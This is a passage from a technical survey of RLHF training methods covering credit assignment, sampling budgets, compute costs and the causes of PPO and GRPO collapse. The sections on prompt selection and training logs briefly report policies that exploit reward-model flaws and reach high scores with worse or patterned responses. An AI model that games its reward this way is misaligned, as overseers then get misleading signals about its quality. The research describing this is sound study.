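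Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) traces it to standard RLHF, where the reward model scores only completed responses. It addresses the problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a total among contributors according to how much each one adds, on average, to combinations of the others. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes RED, a method that needs less computation and uses linear regression on the reward model's internal states to estimate what each token contributed. RED improved PPO training compared with giving every token equal credit.

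Other methods keep the single score but vary how strongly it applies to each token. *ARCA* (2026) gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so equal credit means a weight of 1/T for each of T tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. In both methods the weights cannot be negative, so the 399 good tokens in the example would still become less probable, though perhaps by a smaller amount.

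Scoring intermediate steps is more direct but harder to apply broadly. Hou and colleagues trained reward models to score each step of a maths solution, using automatic labels. These models were better at picking correct answers in maths than models that scored only the outcome. They had no consistent advantage in science or programming, where they had no step labels for training.

### More responses or more prompts

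The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of independent samples. Going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt therefore halves the noise in that prompt's estimate but takes four times as much compute. Halving the noise again requires 64 responses.

The noise in the whole update falls more slowly, because prompts also differ from one another. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the two sources. With n prompts and m responses to each, the variance of the update is

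W/(nm) + B/n

where W is the variance among responses to the same prompt and B is the variance between prompts. Extra responses per prompt reduce only the first term. If W and B are equal, going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt reduces the noise by about 8%, whereas using four times as many prompts halves it. For a fixed total of responses, the variance is lowest with one response to each prompt.

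Choi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards. Eight responses to each prompt consistently gave noisier updates than one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and the gap was larger when the prompts covered several subjects. However, both conditions used baselines that the researchers had computed beforehand from eight further responses per prompt. GRPO doesn't have baselines in advance, so it must generate several responses to each prompt to calculate them.

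*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also favours more prompts. It accounts for the compute needed to process each prompt, which is used only once however many responses the policy generates. The best number of responses per prompt grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio of this compute to the compute needed to generate one response, so long prompts with short answers justify more responses each.

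Gradients can remain noisy even with many responses. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated how similar the gradients from different maths problems were, then repeated the estimates with fresh responses from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 32 responses per problem, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.30. It rose to 0.49 with 128 responses and 0.79 with 512.

### Early evidence of diminishing returns

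Hou and colleagues measured how much the final policy improves when it trains on more responses per prompt. They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on human preferences for chat and on correct answers for maths and code, so the setup was partway between ordinary RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the main experiment, they used PPO to train a 9-billion-parameter policy on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. The number of updates stayed the same, so generating 16 responses per prompt took four times as much compute as generating 4.

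Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses from 1 to 4. This table gives scores on MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Responses per prompt | Reward model | Algorithm | Average | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | – | – | 50.7 | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 |
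| 4 | 9B | PPO | 52.3 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 9B | GRPO | 52.0 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 32B | PPO | 53.5 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 32B | GRPO | 53.6 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 |
| 16 | 9B | PPO | 53.0 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 |
| 16 | 9B | GRPO | 53.1 | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| 16 | 32B | PPO | 53.6 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 |
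| 16 | 32B | GRPO | 53.9 | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 |

With PPO and the larger reward model, quadrupling the responses raised the average by 0.1 points. With the smaller reward model, it raised the average by 0.7 points, but using four responses with the larger reward model gave a higher average. This suggests that errors in the reward model limited the policy more than noise did, since extra responses reduce noise but cannot correct a consistently wrong score.

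These benchmarks mostly test whether answers are correct. AlignBench tests open-ended answers, which is closer to the main use of RLHF today, and the score on it fell significantly at 16 responses. The smaller reward model also did better than the larger one on AlignBench. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger reward models may overfit the noise in human preferences.

Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter policy. A larger policy starts from a higher score and has less room to improve, so the smaller gain doesn't show that RLHF works worse at scale.

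PPO also gained much less than best-of-N selection, which generates N responses from the supervised checkpoint and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model could evidently identify better responses than the policy learned to write through PPO. The comparison slightly favours best-of-N, because it generates N responses every time someone uses the model, whereas PPO needs extra responses only during training.

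### What later experiments changed

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the largest later test of the plateau in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems with verifiable rewards. They fixed the total number of responses, rather than the number of updates, and studied how best to divide that total among prompts, responses per prompt and updates.

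The best number of responses per prompt rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 8 responses per prompt, scores rose quickly and then stalled, while with larger numbers they rose more slowly at first but kept improving for longer. On easier problems, which the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, the best number eventually reached 512. It levelled off sooner on hard problems, where many of the extra responses went to problems the model never solved. Training on 500 problems instead of 6,000 also lowered the limit, to 256, and using 512 led to overfitting.

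The plateau at 4 to 16 responses is therefore not a general property of reinforcement learning on language models. It may still hold for RLHF, because automatic checks of maths answers don't have a reward model's systematic errors. Cheng and colleagues didn't test fewer than 8 responses, so their results can't confirm or rule out the large gain that Hou and colleagues saw between 1 and 4.

The results of Cheng and colleagues seem to conflict with the variance formula, which favours one response per prompt. They attribute the benefit of more responses to reduced interference between problems, where an update that helps on one problem hurts on another. With more responses per problem, improvement was more even, and fewer problems ended up unsolved. The variance formula describes only the noise in a single update, so it leaves out such effects over a whole run. Choi and colleagues, however,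 predicted the baseline from the policy's internal states, and with only two responses per prompt their method outperformed a strong variant of GRPO that used eight. Some of the need for large groups may therefore come from how GRPO computes its baseline.

### When more prompts do not help

More prompts in each batch make an update less noisy, but a larger collection of prompts doesn't necessarily improve the final policy. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to ByteDance's existing 1 million. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on their test set with or without the new prompts. When training included the new prompts, performance peaked after about 3,500 updates and then declined.

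To find out why, Shen and colleagues examined the scores of the policy's responses to the new prompts. Their reward model compared each response with a reference, which was a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several responses from the supervised checkpoint for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but the researchers read them and found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well by exploiting flaws in the reward model. This exploitation was more frequent and more severe among responses with higher scores.

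Their selection method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the prompts with the lowest scores:

1. The policy responds to each new prompt, and the reward model scores the response.
2. The researchers normalise the scores within each subject, because some subjects score higher than others.
3. They keep the lowest-scoring 10% and add these prompts to the original million.
4. They run PPO again on the combined set.

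Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance. Shen and colleagues conclude that good training prompts are scarce. A prompt on which the policy can easily exploit the reward model uses up responses and reinforces the wrong behaviour.

On a harder test set, Pre-PPO raised the overall score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on maths and code before other tasks brought it to 35.4. In a human evaluation, the two changes together raised the score from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01). The gains were clearest in science, maths and coding, where a reference answer or a program can check the response. Scores for creative writing and instruction following also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the evidence is weaker for the tasks where teams most need human feedback.

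The same study supports Hou and colleagues' comparison with best-of-N. RLHF did only about as well as sampling five responses from the supervised checkpoint and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest.

### The computing and memory behind each response

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe in *RPEG* how a single PPO step runs large models six times. The policy generates the responses, and the reward, reference and value models each process them. The policy and value models then train on the results.

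The table below estimates the computing and memory needed if all four models have 7 billion parameters. One unit of computing is a forward pass, in which a model processes a token without learning from it. Training on a token takes about three units, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The memory figures assume 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen model and 16 for a model in training, a common set-up that also stores gradients, the optimiser's running averages and a more precise copy of the parameters.

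| Model | Job | Computing per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates responses, then trains | 4 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | 1 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Scores responses | 1 | 14 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the score to provide a baseline, then trains | 4 | 112 GB |
| Total | | 10 | 252 GB |

GRPO has no value model, which reduces the total to 6 units and 140 GB. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on existing responses instead of generating new ones. The models can differ in size, and *HybridFlow* (2024) notes that teams can pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with 70-billion-parameter reward and value models. At 16 bytes per parameter, that value model alone would need about 1.1 terabytes.

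Generation also takes memory, because the policy stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a standard design stores about half a megabyte per token, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens each, generated together, would take about 33 GB of memory.

### The share of time spent on generation

Generation accounts for only a tenth of the arithmetic in the PPO example, but it usually takes more time than any other stage. The policy has to generate tokens one at a time, so a response of 400 tokens takes 400 consecutive steps. The reward model can process the finished response in a single pass.

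Long responses make this worse, since in the simplest set-up the update cannot start until the last response is complete. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined a million chatbot conversations and found that the median response was 378 tokens long, but one in twenty exceeded 1,373. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a training step of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which 99% of responses were complete within 30 seconds but the last took about 123, so three-quarters of the generation time went on the final 1% of responses.

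The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on response length. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% with fairly short responses and 58% with long reasoning, and cite earlier reports of 70% to over 90%. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took well under half the time in an inexpensive first stage and more than 80% in the second, which used long reasoning. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed each part of a step while training 8-billion-parameter models on maths.

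| Source | Training | Time spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF with all four models | over 68% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter responses | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7B model, first 20 steps | 58–71% |
| Iso and colleagues | Maths, from a pretrained model | 66% |
| Iso and colleagues | Maths, from a reasoning model | 72% |
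| *CantoneseLLM v2* | First stage, 8B and 30B models | 37% and 23% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Second stage, 8B and 30B models | 81% and 87% |

Only the first row comes from a measurement of RLHF with a full set of models. The highest figures probably overstate the share in ordinary RLHF, because chat responses are shorter than written-out reasoning and RLHF has to run a reward model, while a maths task needs only a quick check.

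Teams can speed up generation without changing what the policy learns from. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them all at once, using an acceptance rule that leaves the policy's own probabilities unchanged. Iso and colleagues used this to make generation up to 1.8 times as fast, but the whole training step became only 1.41 times as fast because the other stages took as long as before. Even instant generation would have made that step only about three times as fast. Some systems also score finished responses while the policy is still writing others. According to Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, generation need not be the bottleneck if these stages overlap enough.

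The alternative is to generate fewer responses. GRPO wastes a prompt's responses when they all score the same. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a method that tries a few responses first and generates the rest only for prompts with mixed results. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) applies a similar rule repeatedly within each step. Both methods rely on verifiable rewards, and the saving may be smaller with a reward model's graded scores.

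It is hard to tell which of these methods saves the most compute overall. A faster step saves nothing if training then needs more steps, and of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 had reported improvements in both generation speed and the amount of generation needed for learning. Total compute use is also rarely published. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as much as continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined. Failed attempts took another 775 GPU-hours.

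## How the policy update becomes unstable

An update can damage a policy so badly that further training does not repair it. In supervised fine-tuning, a bad update leaves the training data unchanged, so later updates can correct it. In RLHF, the policy writes the responses it learns from. If an update makes it write nonsense, it then trains on that nonsense, and the scores give little guidance on how to recover.

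Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, deliberately caused such a failure while training a simulated robot. They briefly raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and PPO collapsed and never recovered. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, stayed stable, although all three had performed about equally well until then. This may be because SAC and TD3 keep learning from stored experience, whereas PPO soon discards its data.

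### One PPO update

PPO updates a language model in six steps:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm applies the KL penalty token by token.
3. The value model's predictions turn these rewards into an advantage for each token, which estimates how much better that token was than the policy's average choice.
4. The training software divides the token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated it.
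5. A clip removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1.
6. The optimiser changes the policy's parameters.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat several times on the same responses. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, for example, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) generated 128 responses at a time and used 32 of them for each update.

Sampling is useful only if the responses differ. Entropy measures how much they vary. It is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely, but only 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Entropy normally falls during training as good responses become more probable. If it falls too early, the policy stops sampling alternatives, which is called entropy collapse. With two possible responses of probability p and 1 − p, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p). A policy that gives the worse response a probability of 99% therefore learns about 25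 times more slowly than one that gives each response 50%.

Scoring can fail when a few responses receive extreme scores and dominate the update. The policy may also exploit the reward model's errors, in which case even a stable update makes the policy worse.

The advantage depends on the value model, which predicts the final score from the prompt and the tokens so far. PPO usually calculates the advantage with a method called generalised advantage estimation:

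δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here V_t is the prediction before token t, and r_t is the reward for that token, which includes the reward model's score only at the end of the response. The constant γ discounts later rewards, and λ controls how much the estimate relies on actual rewards instead of predictions.

Suppose γ is 1 and there is no KL penalty. The value model predicts a score of 0.2 before a token and 0.6 after it, and the full response scores 0.5. With λ = 0, the token's advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With λ = 1, it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the value model had mistakenly predicted 0.7 before the token, both advantages would be negative, and the update would make a good token less probable. Such errors add noise that cancels out on average when λ is 1, but they also bias the update when λ is smaller.

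Setting γ or λ slightly below 1 greatly reduces the weight of later prediction errors in long responses. If γλ is 0.95, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6%. In *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that act over several turns, both constants had to stay at 1 when PPO treated each token as a separate action. The value model also had to learn 5 to 10 times as fast as the policy, or training could stall or diverge.

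The clip then limits how far the policy can profit from changing a token's probability. PPO maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. A common value of ε is 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability disappears once the ratio passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it disappears below 0.8.

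This protection has several gaps:

- The clip acts only after a ratio has crossed a limit. One large step can carry it far beyond, and the clip does not pull it back.
- The limits start afresh with each batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable. The KL penalty is needed to limit this total drift.
- If a token with a negative advantage has become three times as probable, the formula leaves the ratio at 3, and the correction is three times as strong as usual.
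- The limits restrain rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its incentive disappears, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. This can speed up the fall in entropy.

Negative updates carry a further risk because they lower the probability of tokens that the policy wrote, and that probability moves to other tokens, which may be worse. The size of the update on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Positive updates therefore shrink as the token becomes more likely, with a factor of 0.01 at a probability of 99%, while negative updates grow as the token becomes less likely, with a factor of 0.99 at 1%. The policy seldom writes any particular rare token, but a long response can contain many rare tokens. Repeated negative updates can spread probability onto garbled text.

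### Warning signs in the training logs

The reward score and the training loss don't reliably show whether PPO is working. In Zheng and colleagues' standard PPO run, the loss converged smoothly and the score rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses correspondingly better. The KL divergence, the average length of responses and their perplexity, which is low when the policy assigns high probability to its own words, were more informative. When the policy collapsed, it wrote longer responses with lower perplexity because it had settled on patterns that earned unusually high scores.

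These and other measurements can help engineers narrow down the cause:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises quickly | The policy is moving beyond the responses that the reward model can judge |
| Response length | Keeps rising | The policy has settled on a long pattern that scores well |
| Perplexity | Falls sharply | The policy repeats a fixed pattern |
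| Entropy | Falls towards zero | The policy has stopped trying alternatives |
| Entropy | Jumps | The policy is spreading probability onto unsuitable tokens |
| Gradient size | Spikes | A few tokens or responses dominate the update |
| Difference between the probabilities in the generation and training software | Grows | Numerical errors are distorting the update |

The same symptom can have several causes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, catalogued faults from large training runs on Huawei's chips. They traced falling rewards and rising KL divergence to poor optimiser settings, badly configured rewards or penalties, and inadequate limits on gradient size. Differences between the generation and training software could come from rounding or from errors in copying the model's weights. Such faults often appear only after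 long training, so the researchers reproduced them in smaller copies of the models, which needed 50% to 87.5% fewer chips.

Collapse may be easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that several measurements drifted together before a collapse, but no single one was reliable in every case. They identified this pattern in runs whose outcome they already knew.

### The PPO-max recipe

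In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested which of PPO's many implementation details kept RLHF stable. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and 28,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their study is therefore more direct evidence about RLHF than most later work on instability, although the models were much weaker than current ones.

| Change to standard PPO | Result |
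|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | No clear improvement |
| Normalising and tightly clipping rewards | More stable, but the same collapse seemed likely in longer runs |
| Normalising and tightly clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Adding a KL penalty at each token | Lasting stability |
| Adding a bonus for entropy | Stable only with the right settings, with no clear advantage over the KL penalty |
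| Training the value model before the policy | More stable |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that constraints on the policy mattered most. They used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, while Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen little effect. The results may not conflict, since the effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the rewards.

They combined the most effective changes into a recipe called PPO-max:

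- Normalise rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, clip them, and then apply the KL penalty.
- Start the value model from the reward model, and train it alone before changing the policy.
- Limit the overall size of the gradient, and clip the value model's loss.
- Keep only a small store of generated responses, so that the policy trains on recent ones.
- Mix in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's language skills.

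PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human evaluators preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised checkpoint's 5% of the time, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability more than final performance, and a more tightly constrained policy can be stable partly because it learns less. When they calculated the probability ratio against the reference model as well as applying the KL penalty, training became even more stable, but the final policy was worse.

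Many later training runs lack two parts of this recipe. GRPO has no value model to train in advance, and runs with verifiable rewards often omit the KL penalty.

### The tanking of online RLHF

Collapse also occurs without PPO. Asghari and colleagues used a simulated annotator in their experiments on reducing the number of labels needed. Online RLHF improved the policy at first but then "tanked" after some number of batches.

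Their algorithm had no value model and no clipped ratio. For a response Y paired with another response Y′, it multiplied the gradient of Y's log-probability by this signal:

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½

It also penalised the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent parameters. This average gradually follows the policy, unlike a frozen reference model, so the penalty slows drift but doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

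The algorithm used each pair of responses in both orders, so every positive update came with a negative one of equal strength. If the reward model gives Y a 90% chance of beating Y′, the signals are +0.4 for Y and −0.4 for Y′. Asghari and colleagues prevented tanking by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, the signals become +0.45 and −0.35. When the responses are equally good, both become slightly more probable.

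Adding a constant to every signal may help because the policy could choose only from its five most probable tokens at each position. Under that restriction, the constant moves probability towards those five tokens and away from all others. Tokens outside the top five never appear in the responses, so no score can correct them directly if negative updates make them more probable. If the responses were a fair sample from the policy, the constant would make no difference on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient.

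Asghari and colleagues compared the nudge with two simpler remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on tanking | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Delays it | The policy performs worse than with the nudge |
| Keeping a policy from before the collapse | Avoids its effects | The policy performs worse than with the nudge, and learning stops |
| Affirmative nudge | Prevents it in the experiment | One more constant to tune |

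Early stopping also requires a reliable way to choose the best policy. For offline RLHF, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 tuning prompts. This is easy with a simulated annotator, but with people it would require many additional judgements. The nudge avoids these extra judgements, although the evidence for it comes from one model family and one simulated annotator.

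### Numerical mismatch between generation and training

Most training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to calculate gradients. Both run the same model, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training treats responses from the first program as though the second had generated them, which biases the gradient.

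Small errors can accumulate over a response. Suppose the two programs differ by 0.01 in the log-probability of each token, and a response has 500 tokens. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 5, and the probability of the whole response differs by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, so the typical total is √500 × 0.01, or about 0.22, and the factor is about 1.25. With 5,000 tokens, the factor for independent errors rises to about 2, so mismatch is more dangerous for long reasoning responses than for ordinary chat.

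PPO's clip does not solve this problem. An error of 0.01 changes a token's ratio by 1%, far less than the 20% limit. Standard GRPO implementations also calculate both probabilities in the ratio with the training software, so a difference between the programs does not appear in the ratio.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the problem to how computers store numbers. Most language models use BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for precision. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format has 10 bits for precision, so its next number is about 1.00098, a gap one-eighth as large. BF16 became popular because it can store much larger and smaller numbers, which makes pretraining easier.

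Qi and colleagues found that switching from BF16 to FP16 nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable. This held for several algorithms, including GRPO, for both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, and in two separate training systems. The change requires only a few lines of code, although FP16's narrower range means that the software has to scale gradients up to stop small ones from becoming zero. The benefit came from closer agreement between the two programs, as precision itself had little effect on the quality of the answers. Before any reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.9% of problems from a 2024 maths competition in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16.

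The main alternative is to correct the update by weighting each token or response by the ratio of its two probabilities. Weights for single tokens leave some bias, while weights for whole responses vary so much that learning slows down. Common versions therefore cap large weights or discard the responses that have them. According to Qi and colleagues, existing implementations add about 25% to the computation needed for training. They also improve the policy as the training software calculates it, even though users receive responses from the generation software.

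Qi and colleagues studied reasoning tasks, but in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) came closer to standard RLHF. They used PPO with a learned reward model, although they made their preference data automatically by damaging good text. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, BF16 could produce probability ratios above one million within the first few steps. Haque and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, skipped batches with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous parameters whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

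None of the study's 15 final runs collapsed, but only three improved the reward significantly, and one made it significantly worse. A stable run can also be faulty. In one test, the software had mistakenly frozen the parameters that PPO was supposed to train, so the policy never changed even though the program generated responses and calculated losses as usual.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

Rounding errors can do more damage in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of parameters, called experts. A router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make the generation and training programs pick different experts and so calculate the token's probability with different parameters.

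*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies these routing differences as the primary source of instability in such models. Its remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records the router's output during generation and reuses it in training. This substantially reduced the mismatch and stabilised training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that routing also worsens the problem of old data. When a policy trains several times on the same responses, its router can change, so it may process them with different experts from those that generated them.

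Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, measured how the mismatch grew during training with verifiable rewards. They divided each token's probability in the training software by its probability in the generation software, then took the standard deviation of these ratios. The last two columns below convert their figures into the typical factor by which the two probabilities of a 500-token response would differ, assuming independent errors.

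| Model | Mismatch at start | Mismatch later | Factor at start | Factor later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.0142 | 0.0266 | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (ordinary) | 0.0106 | 0.0108 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The mixture-of-experts model's responses could be about 8,000 tokens long, and at that length the factor would rise from about 3.6 to 11. The two models also differed in size and training problems, so routing may not explain the whole difference.

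The mismatch can grow even though the system copies the latest parameters to the generation software at every step. Dong and colleagues argue that systematically distorting token weights can push the policy towards parameters for which the two programs disagree more. In their test, giving 20% more weight to tokens with a probability below 10% was enough to make the mismatch grow. Random changes to the weights, which cancelled out on average, did not make it grow.

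PPO-style clipping also distorts the weights, because it removes some tokens from the update. Tighter clipping of individual tokens made the mismatch grow faster, but clipping whole responses did not. Clipping is meant to prevent large updates, but it can therefore cause a different instability in these models. Weighting tokens to correct for the mismatch slowed its growth but did not stop it.

Dong and colleagues' explanation is compatible with Qi and colleagues'. Rounding could create the initial mismatch, which biased updates then enlarge. A larger mismatch distorts the next update more, creating a feedback loop. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data did not prevent collapse. In such a run, early stopping can save a usable policy but does not make it safe to continue training.

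*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reduces the weight of tokens whose routing has changed, rather than replaying the router's choices. This kept entropy higher than competing methods did in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Minimum weights of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but a minimum of 0.2 suppressed too much of the learning signal. *Router Drift Control*, which appeared in October 2026, addresses the same problem. Its experiments used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ when generation and training took turns, but 1 × 10⁻⁶ when they ran at the same time, which makes the policy train on older responses.

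### Rival explanations of GRPO collapse

GRPO avoids the difficulty of training a value model, but it can collapse in other ways. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.52 therefore become advantages of −1 and +1, the same as scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would. When a reward model gives graded scores, a difference that is mostly noise can cause as large an update as a real difference in quality.

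The clearest examples of collapse involve agents that use tools over several turns. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine, with a reward based on whether the final answer was correct. Standard GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they tested.

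Deng and colleagues blame negative updates. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses to one set of questions began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO nevertheless gave every token in an incorrect response the same negative advantage, including the tokens of that useful search. In the run they examined most closely, collapse developed in three stages:

1. At first, the reward rose, but the probability of correct responses barely changed.
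2. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability fell steadily while the reward kept rising.
3. After step 120, it fell sharply, gradients grew, and the reward began to decline.

Entropy also surged before collapse, and the policy began to write random tokens. Falling entropy is therefore only one kind of warning.

One remedy, LLDS, penalises an update when it lowers the total probability of an action in a response that scored at or above the group's average. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less probable. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a weight of 0.2 kept training stable for at least 500 steps.

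The original 7-billion-parameter base model trained with LLDS answered an average of 48.0% of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 35.0% for GRPO. The GRPO result came from the best checkpoint before collapse in an earlier study, so this is also a comparison with early stopping. Stabilizing training produced a better policy than stopping before collapse, as it did with Asghari and colleagues' nudge.

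Li and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that GRPO's advantages are too noisy when an agent interacts with an unpredictable environment, and too uniform because every turn receives the same credit. The policy then overtrains on the easier turns. They used a simulated shopping website (WebShop) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) to compare GRPO with ordinary PPO and with a version that estimates one advantage per turn. The table gives average rewards, which are not comparable between the two tasks.

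| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

GRPO collapsed in three of the five settings, and PPO in none. Neither removing the division by the standard deviation nor removing the KL penalty prevented collapse, and using more questions with fewer responses each only delayed it. Even when PPO training was stable, Qwen3 performed much better on WebShop without written-out reasoning than with it.

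Numerical mismatch is a third possible cause. Deng and colleagues object that it does not explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO on these tasks. Clipping whole responses had kept the mismatch from growing in Dong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, but GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips this way, still collapsed in Deng and colleagues' search experiment. This suggests that mismatch is not the only cause.

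Deng and colleagues' explanation overlaps with Li and colleagues', because both start from the fact that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO's value model can distinguish a good search from a bad final answer, which fits both accounts. LLDS prevented collapse without assigning credit more precisely, which somewhat favours Deng and colleagues' account. However, any penalty that restrains harmful changes might stabilise training, whatever the original cause. Repeating the runs with only the number format changed would help to distinguish these explanations from mismatch.

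These results may overstate the risk for ordinary RLHF. A chat response usually involves no search results or other outside text, and a reward model gives graded scores instead of checking the final answer. The mechanism can still apply, because negative updates also penalize the good parts of a poor chat response.

### Avoiding reinforcement learning with DPO

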